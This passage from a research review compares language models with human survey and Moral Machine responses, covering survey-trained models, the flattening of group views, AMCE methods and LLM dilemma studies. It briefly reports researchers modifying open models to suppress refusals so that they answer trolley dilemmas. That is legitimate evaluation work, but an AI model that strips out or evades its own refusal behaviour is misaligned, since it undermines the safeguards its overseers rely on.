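Before training, Llama 2 7B was barely better than the uniform baseline. Training reduced the distances on OpinionQA by 32% to 40% according to this table, although the paper's summary gives 32% to 46%. The gains were about as large on the GSS, which is the stricter test because Pew sometimes repeats questions in later surveys. After training, the best model was still about three times as far from the human answers as a new sample of respondents would be.

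The size of these distances suggests that Suh and colleagues divided them by the length of the answer scale, as OpinionQA's formula does. If so, the uniform baseline has an average alignment of about 0.82 with the 22 groups. A uniform guess would therefore have done better on average than text-davinci-003 did in the OpinionQA study's 2023 steering test, where the model scored between 0.73 and 0.77 for the groups, even with the best of three prompts for each question.

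The trained models also improved on groups that were not in the training data. For age groups, training Llama 2 7B closed about 45% of the gap between prompting and a new sample of respondents, close to the 47% for groups it had trained on. When the prompt named one education group, the trained model's predictions fitted groups with similar education better than groups with very different education, as real answers do. The untrained model didn't show this pattern, so training did more than shift predictions towards typical American answers.

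More training data would probably help, but slowly. A quarter of the data produced more than 70% of the improvement. Suh and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that 25 times as much data would bring Mistral 7B to a distance of 0.07. They also mention two projects that trained models on the World Values Survey to predict whole countries' answers.

Training a model to identify the most popular answer does not ensure that it predicts the full distribution of answers well. Suh and colleagues tested an earlier method, Modular Pluralism, which combines several models trained on texts from different communities. It reduced errors in predicting the top answer from 73% to 56%, but its predictions' distance from the full distribution was 0.285, much worse than the uniform baseline.

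### Flattened groups and exaggerated differences

An average distance doesn't show whether a model makes the members of a group too similar or the groups too different. In *Large language models that replace human participants*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) used open-ended questions to study the first problem, which they call flattening. They recruited 3,200 people in the United States and compared their answers with those of four models from 2023, including GPT-4, for 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. The questions covered life as a member of the group, political issues such as immigration, and tasks such as judging whether a message is offensive.

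The models' answers were less varied than people's for nearly every group and by nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted 100 answers to a question into five categories, those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically fell into only three. When asked about life as a non-binary person, the models often described how hard it is to have one's pronouns ignored, while real respondents pointed out that non-binary people don't all use the same pronouns. Raising the temperature, which makes answers more random, didn't solve the problem because GPT-4 began to write nonsense before its answers became as varied as people's.

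Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson also asked people to answer as members of groups they did not belong to. For some identities, the models' answers were closer to these outsiders' answers than to those of the group itself. On the question about life in American society, this happened in 18 of 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision and in 16 of 24 for non-binary people. One GPT-4 answer about immigration, written as someone with impaired vision, began with the explanation that the speaker couldn't fully see the crowds at the border. Putting a name typical of the group in the prompt, instead of stating the identity, often brought the models' answers closer to those of Black men and women, but had less effect for white people.

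The researchers attribute these problems to the way models learn from text. Writers rarely state their own identity, so a phrase such as "a blind person" often comes from someone who can see. Training also rewards the most likely continuation, which makes models less likely to produce the less common views within a group. The researchers therefore expected newer models trained in the same way to have the same problems.

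Grief-Albert and colleagues provide evidence that later training causes much of the flattening. Their base models, trained only to predict text, gave much more varied answers than the instruction-tuned versions, whose replies were 8 to 14 times as similar to each other in wording. The base models understated the differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans, showing them at about 70% of their size in Pew's data, while the tuned models exaggerated them to about twice their real size.

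Models also exaggerate in this way on subjects that aren't political. In the book ratings collected by Meister and colleagues, Democrats answered "very unlikely" 33% of the time when asked whether they would read a given book. The models' simulated Democrats gave that answer only 13% of the time, which fits a stereotype of Democrats as keen readers. The error was much smaller when the prompt included the group's real ratings of five similar books.

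### What the newer studies change about political lean

In 2023, OpenAI's tuned models appeared closer to liberals than to conservatives. Jang et al. and Grief-Albert et al. used newer models, but they measured how well the models predict people's answers, not whose views the models express by default. Their results therefore can't show whether this liberal lean has changed.

An instruction-tuned model that gives nearly the same answer every time can look strongly partisan on a question that divides members within each party. The same model may estimate the public's answers fairly well when asked for percentages. A liberal lean in its own answers is therefore weak evidence that it can't predict what conservatives think.

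Small differences between groups can also wrongly suggest that a model leans politically. In tests by Suh and colleagues, before training on survey data, Llama 2 7B predicted Democrats' answers better than Republicans' (distances of 0.172 and 0.196), but conservatives' better than liberals' (0.169 and 0.192). It did best on moderates (0.151), which fits the near-uniform explanation, since the model was so close to the uniform baseline. After training, the distances were 0.099 for Democrats and 0.105 for Republicans, and the gap between liberals and conservatives had also almost disappeared.

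## The Moral Machine: 40 million choices about whom a self-driving car should spare

The Moral Machine's respondents were volunteers who found a website and decided to play, unlike the members of OpinionQA's survey panel. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) put the site online on June 23, 2016, to learn how people want self-driving cars to act when a crash will kill someone whatever the car does. The site crashed within half an hour. Awad and Dsouza recall in *Inside the Moral Machine* that they had planned it only as a companion survey to a paper published the same day.

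### What visitors saw

Each dilemma shows a self-driving car whose brakes have suddenly failed. In one picture the car stays on course and kills one group, and in the other it swerves and kills another. The site asks "What should the self-driving car do?" and visitors click the outcome they prefer. There is no third option. The pictures have no captions, but visitors can click a button to read a description. The site was in English at first, and by March 2017 it also offered Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish.

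In an example from Awad and colleagues, a self-driving car that stays on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. Someone who wants to protect younger people, punish jaywalking or avoid intervening would let the car stay on course, while someone who thinks passengers should bear the risk of their own car would make it swerve.

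The groups contain one to five characters from a set of 20. The set consists of a man, a woman, a boy, a girl, a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog, a cat, and male and female versions of an elderly person, a large person, an athlete, an executive and a doctor.

Visitors answer dilemmas in sessions of 13. One is completely random, and the other 12 include two for each of these six attributes:

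| Attribute | How the two groups differ |
|---|---|
| Species | People against the same number of pets |
| Number | The same characters on both sides, with one to four more on one side |
| Age | Children against adults, adults against elderly people, or children against elderly people |
| Gender | Women against men of the same type, such as female and male doctors |
| Fitness | Athletes, ordinary adults and large people, with the fitter ones on one side |
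| Social status | People of higher perceived status, such as executives, against people of lower status, such as the homeless |

Three more attributes vary at random in every dilemma: which group dies if the car stays on course, whether one of the groups is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, illegally or without a signal. With all nine attributes, there are about 26 million possible dilemmas, not counting the completely random ones.

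How the dilemmas are constructed affects what the answers mean. In the number dilemmas, the larger group has the same characters as the smaller one plus others, so respondents never have to choose between, say, one child and three adults. In the age dilemmas, the "young" group may be middle-aged adults if the other group is elderly.

After each session, the site showed visitors a summary of their choices beside the average of everyone else's. They could share the summary with friends and play again.

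### Who answered

By December 20, 2017, about 2.3 million people from 233 countries and territories had made 39.61 million choices, roughly 17 each. Awad and colleagues identified each visitor's country from their IP address. One country supplied 448,125 respondents, about a fifth of the total, and only 130 countries had at least 100 respondents.

From October 2016, visitors could also answer questions about their age, gender, education, income, politics and religion. The analysis of these traits uses answers from 492,921 people. Most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties, and only 27% of those who gave their details were women. Awad and colleagues suggest that the visitors resemble the internet-connected, technically minded people who are likely to buy self-driving cars first, but the paper has no data on early buyers to test this.

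The Moral Machine's screening was much lighter than ChaosNLI's. The main analysis excluded only the 33,838 answers that took more than 30 minutes. Random clicking favours neither group, so it makes every preference look weaker than it is. If one visitor in ten clicked at random, the measured preferences would be about a tenth too small.

### The average marginal component effect

Because each dilemma varies several attributes at once, a single choice doesn't show why the visitor made it. A visitor who spares a group of children may do so because of their age or because they were crossing legally. Conjoint analysis separates these influences by comparing many choices in which the attributes vary at random. Its main result is the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which is how much one attribute changes the chance of being spared, averaged over all the other attributes.

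In an invented example, visitors choose between a younger and an older group of pedestrians, and only the crossing signals vary:

| Crossing signals | Younger group spared | Older group spared | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signals | 80% | 20% | 0.60 |
| Younger group crossing legally, older group illegally | 90% | 10% | 0.80 |
| Younger group crossing illegally, older group legally | 40% | 60% | −0.20 |

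The AMCE of being young is the average of the three differences:

AMCE = (0.60 + 0.80 − 0.20)/3 = 0.40

In this example the two groups' chances of being spared add up to 1, so the AMCE can be converted into the share of choices that spared the younger group:

share = (1 + AMCE)/2 = (1 + 0.40)/2 = 70%

The average doesn't show that most people spared the older group in the third row. It also depends on how much weight each row gets. If half of the dilemmas had no signals and a quarter had each of the other arrangements, a simple average over all choices would be 0.45. The Moral Machine shows dilemmas without signals more often, and Awad and colleagues weight the choices to correct for this.

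"The Moral Machine Experiment" calculates the effects of two attributes from only some of the dilemmas. Passengers can't jaywalk, so the comparison of passengers with pedestrians uses only dilemmas without signals. The paper calculates the effect of lawfulness from dilemmas in which one group of pedestrians crosses legally and the other illegally.

The size of an AMCE also depends on which groups face each other. In the main analysis, younger characters always face older ones. If half of the age dilemmas instead set children against children, children would die in those dilemmas whatever the visitor chose, and the AMCE of age would be half as large. A model's AMCEs are therefore comparable with the published ones only if the model answered dilemmas built the same way.

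The method assumes that people make the same choice regardless of when a dilemma appears in the session and which side of the screen each outcome is on. Awad and colleagues checked both assumptions and found only small differences. Preferences were stronger among visitors who had opened the written description, perhaps because some characters are hard to recognize from the pictures. This matters for language models, which usually get the dilemmas as text that identifies each character, such as a doctor.

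An AMCE doesn't show how many people hold a preference. If 49% of visitors always spared the younger group and the other 51% ignored age, the AMCE would be 0.49. It would also be 0.49 if every visitor spared the younger group in about three-quarters of the dilemmas.

### The nine preferences

The AMCE of being young is 0.49, which means that visitors spared the younger group about 75% of the time. The smallest AMCE is 0.06, for staying on course, which visitors chose about 53% of the time. Awad and colleagues present the other worldwide effects only in a chart, but a second chart plots all nine effects for each of the 130 countries. The table lists the preferences from strongest to weakest worldwide, with approximate ranges from the second chart. The last column converts these ranges into shares with the formula above.

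| Preference | AMCE in different countries | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| People over pets | 0.3 to 0.7 | 65% to 85% |
| More characters over fewer | 0.4 to 0.6 | 70% to 80% |
| Younger over older | 0.4 to 0.6 | 70% to 80% |
| Legal over illegal crossing | 0.25 to 0.45 | 63% to 73% |
| Higher over lower status | 0.2 to 0.5 | 60% to 75% |
| Fitter over less fit | 0.05 to 0.25 | 53% to 63% |
| Women over men | 0 to 0.3 | 50% to 65% |
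| Pedestrians over passengers | 0 to 0.2 | 50% to 60% |
| Staying over swerving | 0 to 0.09 | 50% to 55% |

Even the strongest preferences had a large minority of choices against them. In the average country, perhaps a quarter of choices spared the smaller group, although the larger group contained the same characters plus others. Some visitors who chose this way may have followed a simple rule, such as never making the car swerve. Others may have been careless, or curious about what the summary page would show about them.

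Awad and colleagues also used the completely random dilemmas to compare individual characters with an ordinary adult. A girl on her own was 15 percentage points more likely to be spared than an adult, and a cat was 16 points less likely. The characters most likely to be spared were the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman. The criminal ranked below the dog and just above the cat.

The visitors' own traits made little difference to their choices. Women favoured female characters more than men did, and religious people favoured humans over pets slightly more than others did. But no preference reversed between men and women, old and young, rich and poor, or conservatives and progressives. OpinionQA's groups, by contrast, often disagree about which answer is right. Information about a visitor's party or income would therefore do little to help a model predict the Moral Machine's answers,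 and the visitor's country would probably help more.

### Three clusters of countries

To look for regional patterns, Awad and colleagues described each of the 130 countries by its nine AMCEs and put these on a common scale. They then used hierarchical clustering, which starts with every country on its own and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups. Three large clusters emerged:

- The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe.
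- The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- The Southern cluster consists of Latin American countries, along with France and some territories with French influence.

The preferences for younger and for higher-status characters are both weakest in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern one. The Southern cluster also has a weaker preference for people over pets and a stronger one for women and fit characters. Each cluster favours pedestrians over passengers, and people crossing legally over those crossing illegally, to about the same extent as the others.

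These comparisons show only how far each country is from the average of all countries, so they are easy to misread as disagreement about whom to save. The lowest national AMCEs for age are around 0.4, which means that even visitors from the countries with the weakest preference spared the younger group in roughly 70% of dilemmas.

The clusters also match cultural regions only in part. Awad and colleagues divided the countries into nine clusters and compared them with nine groups on an established map of world cultures. About 59% of countries belonged to the most common cultural group in their cluster, far more than under random assignment. There were still some unexpected groupings, such as Singapore and Sri Lanka with Germany and the Scandinavian countries, and Brazil with Russia and Poland.

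Several preferences are related to a country's institutions and culture:

- Visitors from individualistic cultures favoured the larger group more strongly, while those from collectivistic cultures had a weaker preference for the young.
- Visitors from richer countries with a stronger rule of law were less willing to spare people who crossed illegally.
- The preference for higher-status characters was stronger in countries with greater economic inequality.
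- The preference for women was stronger where women's health and survival are better relative to men's.

Countries culturally closer to the United States tended to have preferences more similar to American ones, with a correlation of 0.49, where 1 would be a perfect relationship. All seven correlations that Awad and colleagues plot are between 0.29 and 0.5.

"The Moral Machine experiment" describes these patterns as a good sign that the data are reliable, and they do make it unlikely that the national differences are noise. But they are little evidence of how strong the preferences are. If the site attracted young, educated men everywhere, its data could rank countries correctly and still overstate or understate the preferences in each.

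### Reweighting the visitors

Awad and colleagues reweighted the American visitors to test how much the unusual mix of visitors matters. They divided those who had answered the demographic questions into 300 cells by age, gender, income and education, and gave each cell its weight in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. Twenty cells had no visitors, but these cover less than 4% of the population.

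The results hardly changed. The five strongest preferences kept their order and nearly the same size, and only the weak preference between pedestrians and passengers changed noticeably. Differences in age, gender, income and education therefore probably didn't distort the US results much. But the weights, like other survey weights, assume that the people who took part resemble those of the same background who didn't. Awad and colleagues call this a strong assumption, and they didn't repeat the check for the other 129 countries.

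A "human" AMCE also depends on how countries are weighted. In the worldwide averages, countries with more visitors count for more. Giving every country the same weight would make Luxembourg count as much as India, while weighting by population would let a few large countries dominate. Awad and colleagues regard all three options as defensible and open to criticism.

### When people can choose equal treatment

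The Moral Machine's dilemmas force visitors to favour one group, so someone who thinks a car should ignore age cannot say so. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that it is therefore a mistake to interpret these choices as a wish to treat people unequally.

In their first study, they asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how self-driving cars should be programmed, with one question for each attribute except species. The samples roughly matched the two populations in age, gender and ethnicity. About half of the participants had to choose which group to save, as on the Moral Machine, and they favoured the same groups as its visitors had. The others could also choose to treat both groups equally, and most did on every question except the one about saving more people. On the question about gender, 87.7% of those forced to choose would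 save women rather than men, while 97.9% of those who could choose equal treatment did.

The 87.7% also shows how much the form of a question matters. On the Moral Machine, women were spared in at most about 65% of choices in any country. The most likely reason is that the groups in Bigman and Gray's question differed only in gender, while Moral Machine visitors could also base their choice on who was crossing legally and whether the car had to swerve.

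A second study, with 843 Americans, reworded the equal option so that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. In a third study, 89.9% of 993 Americans preferred a car that considers only features of the situation, such as the number of people, to one that also considers personal features.

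In their reply to Bigman and Gray, Awad and colleagues object to the wording of the first study. Two of the options said that the car would "kill" a group, while the third said that it would treat both groups' lives equally. The third option could just as accurately have said that the car kills children and elderly people indiscriminately, which sounds much worse. They point out that the more neutral wording of the second study reduced support for equal treatment by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. They also argue that visitors to the Moral Machine could ignore age, and that the AMCE for age would be close to zero if most had.

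This last argument holds for a majority near 100% but is weaker for a smaller one. The earlier calculation shows that an AMCE of 0.49 is possible even if half the visitors ignored age.

The reply's best evidence is a set of unpublished answers from the Moral Machine. After a session, visitors could set a slider for each of the nine attributes to show how much it should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Among 585,531 people, the most common setting was equal treatment for gender, fitness, passengers against pedestrians, and staying against swerving, but not for species, number, age or lawfulness. The two methods clearly disagreed only on social status, where visitors had favoured higher-status characters in their choices but set the slider to equal treatment.

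Each slider started at an estimate based on the visitor's previous choices rather than at the midpoint, so people who left it near the starting position would appear to confirm those choices. More than 99% moved at least one slider, but only about a third of them moved the slider for some attributes. Awad and colleagues therefore also looked at only the people who had moved each slider, and found the same pattern.

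The two sides agree more than their exchange suggests. Both datasets indicate that most people don't want cars to consider gender, fitness or status, even though forced choices show a preference on all three. The data differ on age. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants chose equal treatment, while the slider settings favoured the young. A language model that refused to rank people by gender would therefore match what most people say they want but score badly against the Moral Machine's choices.

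### Whether the dilemmas can guide car policy

In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving issued rules that put human life above animal life, as visitors to the Moral Machine did, but prohibit any distinction by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues argue that a government that ignores age should expect to explain itself when a car kills a child to save an older person, though they don't argue that governments should follow the public on this. Awad told MIT News in *How should autonomous vehicles be programmed?* that "we don't know yet" how driverless cars should make such decisions.

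The dilemmas also specify exactly who everyone is and who will die, which leaves out most of what makes a real crash difficult. A real car would have to work with probabilities and might not be able to distinguish an executive from anyone else. Bigman and Gray add that a car can treat people equally by not detecting such features, which is also closer to what current cars can do. Nobody knows how often such dilemmas arise on the road. Awad and colleagues reply that the rules need to be settled in advance however rare the cases are, and that they simplified the scenarios to keep the project manageable.

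Bigman and Gray's most forceful objection is that if the site had made people choose between Black and white pedestrians, the totals might well have shown a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants cars to discriminate by race. The same reasoning applies to the status attribute, and the slider responses support it there.

Public opinion may also have changed since 2017. In an earlier version of the paper, Awad and colleagues call the results a baseline from before self-driving cars were in use, and say that views could shift once such cars have killed identifiable people. They also consider the preferences for sparing pedestrians and for staying on course too weak to be very useful in policy debates.

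These doubts matter a great deal if a researcher treats a close match with visitors' choices as evidence that a model has good moral judgment, but less if the aim is only to test whether the model can predict those choices.

### Single choices and average effects

The published data include individual choices as well as the nine averages. *Data and code on the Moral Machine experiment on large language models* (2023) uses the same format and documents it. Each dilemma takes up two rows, one for each group of characters. A row lists the characters, whether they are passengers, what the signal shows, whether they die if the car stays on course or if it swerves, whether the visitor saved them, and the visitor's country.

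In the documentation's example, an American visitor saw a car carrying a baby, a female athlete, a female doctor and a cat. If it stayed on course, it would hit a barrier and kill them. If it swerved, it would kill the same four types of character and a male athlete, all crossing the road legally. The visitor made the car swerve. This choice goes against three of the average preferences: sparing more lives, sparing pedestrians and staying on course.

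A language model can be asked to match either the single choices or the AMCEs, and these test different abilities. In the invented example, people spared the younger group 80%, 90% or 40% of the time, depending on the signals. A model that spared it 70% of the time regardless of the signals would have the right AMCE, 0.40, but would be wrong by 10, 20 and 30 percentage points on the three dilemmas.

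A model can also agree with the majority on nearly every dilemma and still have AMCEs far too large. If it always spared the younger group, its AMCE for age would be 1, about twice the human figure. Text-davinci-003 had the same problem on OpinionQA.

Single dilemmas are the more demanding target, but many have too few answers to show how people's choices divide. About 6 million choices concern each of the six main attributes. There are only about 8,300 age dilemmas, so each has an average of more than 700 choices. But there are 21 million possible number dilemmas, so about 15 million of them can't have appeared. To get reliable human response distributions, a researcher has to select dilemmas that many people happened to see, or combine similar ones. Dividing the answers by country leaves even fewer for each dilemma.

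AMCEs avoid this problem because they pool millions of choices, and the standard error for age is only 0.0008. Researchers have compared models with people on these averages, while SimBench uses text versions of the dilemmas.

### The classic trolley problems

In June 2017 the site added a separate "classic" mode with three versions of the trolley problem, which philosophers have discussed since the 1960s. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports the answers of 70,000 people up to March 2019. It includes only visitors who answered all three questions, from countries with at least 200 such visitors.

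In each version, a runaway railway car will kill five people unless a man in blue sacrifices one other person:

- In Switch, he can divert the car to a side track, where it kills one person.
- In Loop, the side track leads back to the five, and the car stops only because it hits the one person.
- In Footbridge, he can push a large person off a bridge into the car's path.

In Switch, the death is a side effect of saving the five. In Footbridge, the man in blue has to push the victim and use their body to stop the car. Loop lies in between, because the victim's body stops the car but nobody has to touch them.

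On average across the 42 countries, 81% of people chose the sacrifice in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The order was the same in every country, though the percentages varied. Americans, for example, were much more willing than people in China or Japan to sacrifice one person.

Awad and colleagues relate these differences to relational mobility, which is how easily people in a society can form new relationships and leave old ones. They suggest that people who endorse the sacrifices seem less trustworthy to others, which is riskier where friends are hard to replace. Across the 23 countries with data on relational mobility, its correlation with the willingness to sacrifice was 0.67 for Switch, 0.56 for Loop and 0.64 for Footbridge, but the Asian countries account for most of the pattern.

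The sample has the same bias as the main site's. Of the roughly 20,000 people who gave demographic details, 75% were men, 75% were younger than 32 and 73% had been to college. They were also more progressive and less religious than average. The sample's youth may have raised the figure for Footbridge, since people born after 1990 are more accepting of such sacrifices. But *Small-scale utilitarianism* found that acceptance of sacrificing one person to save several was also high in a farming population in Nicaragua, so it isn't limited to young web users.

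As a test for language models, the classic data have the opposite strengths and weaknesses to the main dataset. Everyone answered the same three questions, so the human response distributions are precise. Even in a country with only 200 respondents, the standard error is about 3 percentage points. Respondents also saw a written description of each question, so a model can receive the same text. But there are only three questions, and they are so famous that a model could have learned the usual results from its training text.

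## Language models given the Moral Machine dilemmas

*The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2023) was the first study to put the dilemmas to language models, and several later studies follow its procedure. Takemoto generates new dilemmas using the original rules, so the characters and the nine attributes vary much as they did on the website. Each dilemma becomes two short texts, "Case 1" and "Case 2", which describe what the car does, who dies and who survives. The model must choose which case is better for autonomous driving.

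From thousands of such choices, Takemoto computes the model's nine AMCEs, using the code that Awad and colleagues had published with the human results. The last step is to measure the distance between the model's AMCEs (m₁ to m₉) and the human ones (h₁ to h₉):

distance = √((m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²)

A distance of 0.9 corresponds to a typical difference of 0.3 per attribute. For comparison, a model that chose at random in every dilemma would have nine AMCEs of zero. Its distance from people would be between 1.1 and 1.2, based on the rounded human AMCEs in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024).

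### Pictures, text and refusals

Visitors to the website saw pictures, while the models received text that names every character and explicitly describes some pedestrians as "flouting the law by crossing on the red signal". Visitors who opened the written description had somewhat stronger preferences, so the format may account for a small part of the difference between models and people.

Results from text may also not hold for models that receive images. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) presented a different set of moral dilemmas as text, as captions and as images. With images, the models' choices depended less on trade-offs such as how many people each option would save.

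Models sometimes decline to choose, and Takemoto excluded every answer that didn't clearly pick a case. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave valid answers to about 95% of the dilemmas and Llama 2 7B to about 80%. Llama 2 13B almost never gave one, so Takemoto omitted its results.

Excluding these answers does little harm if refusals are random, but refusals often depend on the subject. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that models give definite answers about people and pets or about the number of lives, but avoid choosing by gender. The AMCE for gender then comes only from the dilemmas the model answered. The score also leaves out the refusals, although most people in Bigman and Gray's studies didn't want cars to choose by gender either.

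To get more answers, Jin and colleagues end the prompt with the beginning of a reply ("it should save…") for the model to complete. They also modified four open models to suppress refusals, and report that these versions' choices were closer to people's.

### Larger models and reasoning models

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) reports the broadest set of results, covering 75 model configurations with 0.27 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Nearly all date from 2024 and 2025. Standard models answered 10,000 dilemmas each, and those that reason at length before answering received 5,000.

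Larger models were closer to people, but the distance fell by only about 21% for each tenfold increase in parameters, so halving it takes about a thousand times as many. The published coefficients imply an average distance of about 1.4 for a model with 1 billion parameters, 1.1 for 10 billion and 0.7 for 1 trillion. By this estimate, models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters were, on average, no closer to people than a coin toss would be.

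Size explains about half of the variation between models. Smaller models differed widely from one another, while larger ones were more consistently near the fitted line. For proprietary models such as GPT and Claude, Takemoto had to use published estimates of their size.

Reasoning also brought models, mainly small ones, closer to people. The coefficients imply that it reduced the distance by about 30% at 1 billion parameters and 9% at 100 billion, but not at 1 trillion. Newer models weren't closer to people than older ones of the same size and type, though two years may be too short to detect gradual improvement.

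Takemoto describes these results as a scaling law for moral judgment. The distance measures only how closely a model's AMCEs match those of the website's self-selected visitors. A model can reduce it by having milder preferences, even if its reasoning about the dilemmas does not improve.

### Exaggerated and reversed preferences

A single distance doesn't show which preferences differ. Ahmad and Takemoto gave 52 models between 5,000 and 50,000 dilemmas each and reported each preference separately. The table gives approximate AMCEs for people and three groups of models from 2023 and 2024. A negative number means the model favours the other group.

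| Preference | People | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus and similar models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People over pets | 0.6 | Over 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 | Over 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Fitter over less fit | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

Many models shared people's strongest preferences but greatly exaggerated them. An AMCE of 0.9 for people over pets means the model spared the people in about 95% of the dilemmas, compared with 80% for visitors. GPT-4 favoured larger groups just as strongly. Some of the largest exaggerations were in preferences that are weak among people, such as the preference for sparing pedestrians.

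Age was an exception. The AMCE for sparing the young is about 0.5 for people but only 0.2 for the GPT-4o models and close to zero for later versions of GPT-3.5. These models are closer than the public to the German ethics commission's rule against distinguishing between people by age.

Ahmad and Takemoto suggest that models pick up protective principles, such as "women and children first", from their training text and apply them too rigidly. This could explain the stronger preference for women and the reversed preference on fitness, but it doesn't fit the weak preference for the young.

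A reversed preference can also come from a misreading. In the 2023 study, Google's PaLM 2 slightly favoured smaller groups. When Takemoto asked for its reasons, it often wrote that its choice would cause fewer deaths, although it had chosen the outcome with more. So its negative AMCE for the number of lives probably doesn't reflect a principle that smaller groups deserve protection.

Updates could change a model's choices abruptly, so results for one version may not hold for the next. One version of Gemini 1.5 Flash had an AMCE of −0.7 for pedestrians over passengers, and the next had 0.7. The first spared the passengers in about 85% of these dilemmas, and the second spared the pedestrians equally often. The distance for Llama's 8B model rose from 0.8 in version 3 to 1.6 in version 3.1, while GPT-4's stayed between 0.6 and 0.8 through a year of updates.

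Open models had a median distance from human responses of 1.2, about the same as deciding by coin toss. The median was 0.9 both for proprietary models and for open models with more than 10 billion parameters.

### A model's own choice and its forecast of people's choices

None of these prompts asks what people would choose. Takemoto's prompt asks which case is better, and that of Jin and colleagues asks whom the car should save, so in both the model states its own choice. The human AMCEs, by contrast, combine the choices of many visitors who often disagreed. In an invented example with two attributes, people and a model choose as follows:

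| | Younger group spared | Women spared |
|---|---|---|
| People | 75% (AMCE 0.50) | 55% (AMCE 0.10) |
| Model | 98% (AMCE 0.96) | 98% (AMCE 0.96) |

The model's choices favor the same side as the majority's on both attributes, so both of its AMCEs have the same sign as the human AMCEs. The distance between the model's AMCEs and the human ones is still √(0.46² + 0.86²), or about 0.98, whereas choosing by coin toss would give a distance of only 0.51.

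The model could be this far from the average and still be right about public opinion. It might well answer 75% if asked what share of visitors spared the younger group. A single visitor who nearly always spared the young and women would also be 0.98 from the average, and might know that others disagree. Testing whether a model can estimate how people's choices divide requires asking it for a forecast, as SimBench does.

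A small distance doesn't show that a model reproduces disagreement either. A model that always gives the same answer to a given dilemma can still come close to the human AMCE for age if it spares the younger group in three-quarters of the age dilemmas.

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) used a different dilemma to compare six models' own choices with their predictions of what people do. Someone witnesses a crime committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The models answered whether it is right to report the crime, whether people report it and whether the models themselves would report it.

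For every model, the median share of "yes" answers to the first question was above 90%. The forecasts of what people do were much lower and fell as the relationship became closer. The models' own decisions were closer to their answers about what is right than to these forecasts. The forecasts may be inaccurate, since the paper doesn't compare them with records of what witnesses do. But the same model clearly can give different answers for itself and for people, and the usual Moral Machine tests record only its answers for itself.

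### The same dilemmas in 107 languages

A model might choose differently when the prompt is in another language. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) starts from the hypothesis that a model's choices resemble those of people who speak the prompt's language, because the model learned from text they wrote. Jin and colleagues ran a much larger test of 19 models with the MultiTP dataset, which contains 460 dilemmas in each of 107 languages, with the two groups presented in both orders. The dilemmas vary only the six main attributes, such as age and gender, and leave out passengers, crossing signals and the choice between staying on course and swerving.

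For each attribute, Jin and colleagues record the share of dilemmas in which the model spares the group in question, from 0 to 1. They then calculate the distance between the model's six shares and people's, which is at most √6, or about 2.45. Takemoto's distances are on a different scale, so the two sets can't be compared directly.

Of the 19 models, Llama 3.1 70B was closest to people, with an average distance of 0.55, and GPT-4o Mini was furthest away, with 1.45. Jin and colleagues attribute GPT-4o Mini's result to its tendency to make the same choice nearly every time, such as always sparing people over pets. Based on the human figures in the previous section, choosing by coin toss would score roughly 0.5, so no model was closer to people than a coin toss would be.

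The models' choices changed with the language, but the differences did not follow the clusters of countries found in the human responses. When Jin and colleagues grouped languages by Llama 3.1 70B's choices, one group contained English, Finnish, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese, while German was grouped with Bengali and Swahili, and Dutch with Tamil and Hausa. The comparison isn't exact, because some languages, such as Spanish, are spoken in countries from more than one human cluster.

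The models also weren't further from people in less widely spoken languages. The correlation between a language's number of speakers and this distance was close to zero for all 19 models. For Llama 3.1 70B, the distance was 0.38 in Chinese, 0.58 in English and 0.37 in Luxembourgish.

This is weaker evidence of equal quality than it seems. Jin and colleagues used Google Translate and had people check the translations in 44 languages, many of which got only one or two ratings. If a poor translation makes a model's choices more random, the model's preferences become milder, which can bring them closer to people's by this measure.

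### Sensitivity to wording and order

To test whether choices depend on the wording, Jin and colleagues used GPT-4 to help reword the opening sentence about the brake failure in five other ways. They tried these versions on two Llama 3 models in 14 languages. In 76% of cases, at least four of the five versions led to the same choice. Agreement between versions was 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Reversing the order of the two groups mattered less. Most of the 19 models kept their choice in at least 95% of cases, though GPT-3 kept its choice in only 87%.

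Other moral choices can depend much more on order. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.2, pairs of short stories in which someone violates a moral principle, such as loyalty or care, and asked them to choose the worse violation. The researchers then checked whether the choices fit a ranking. If a model judges cruelty worse than disloyalty and disloyalty worse than unfairness, it should also judge cruelty worse than unfairness.

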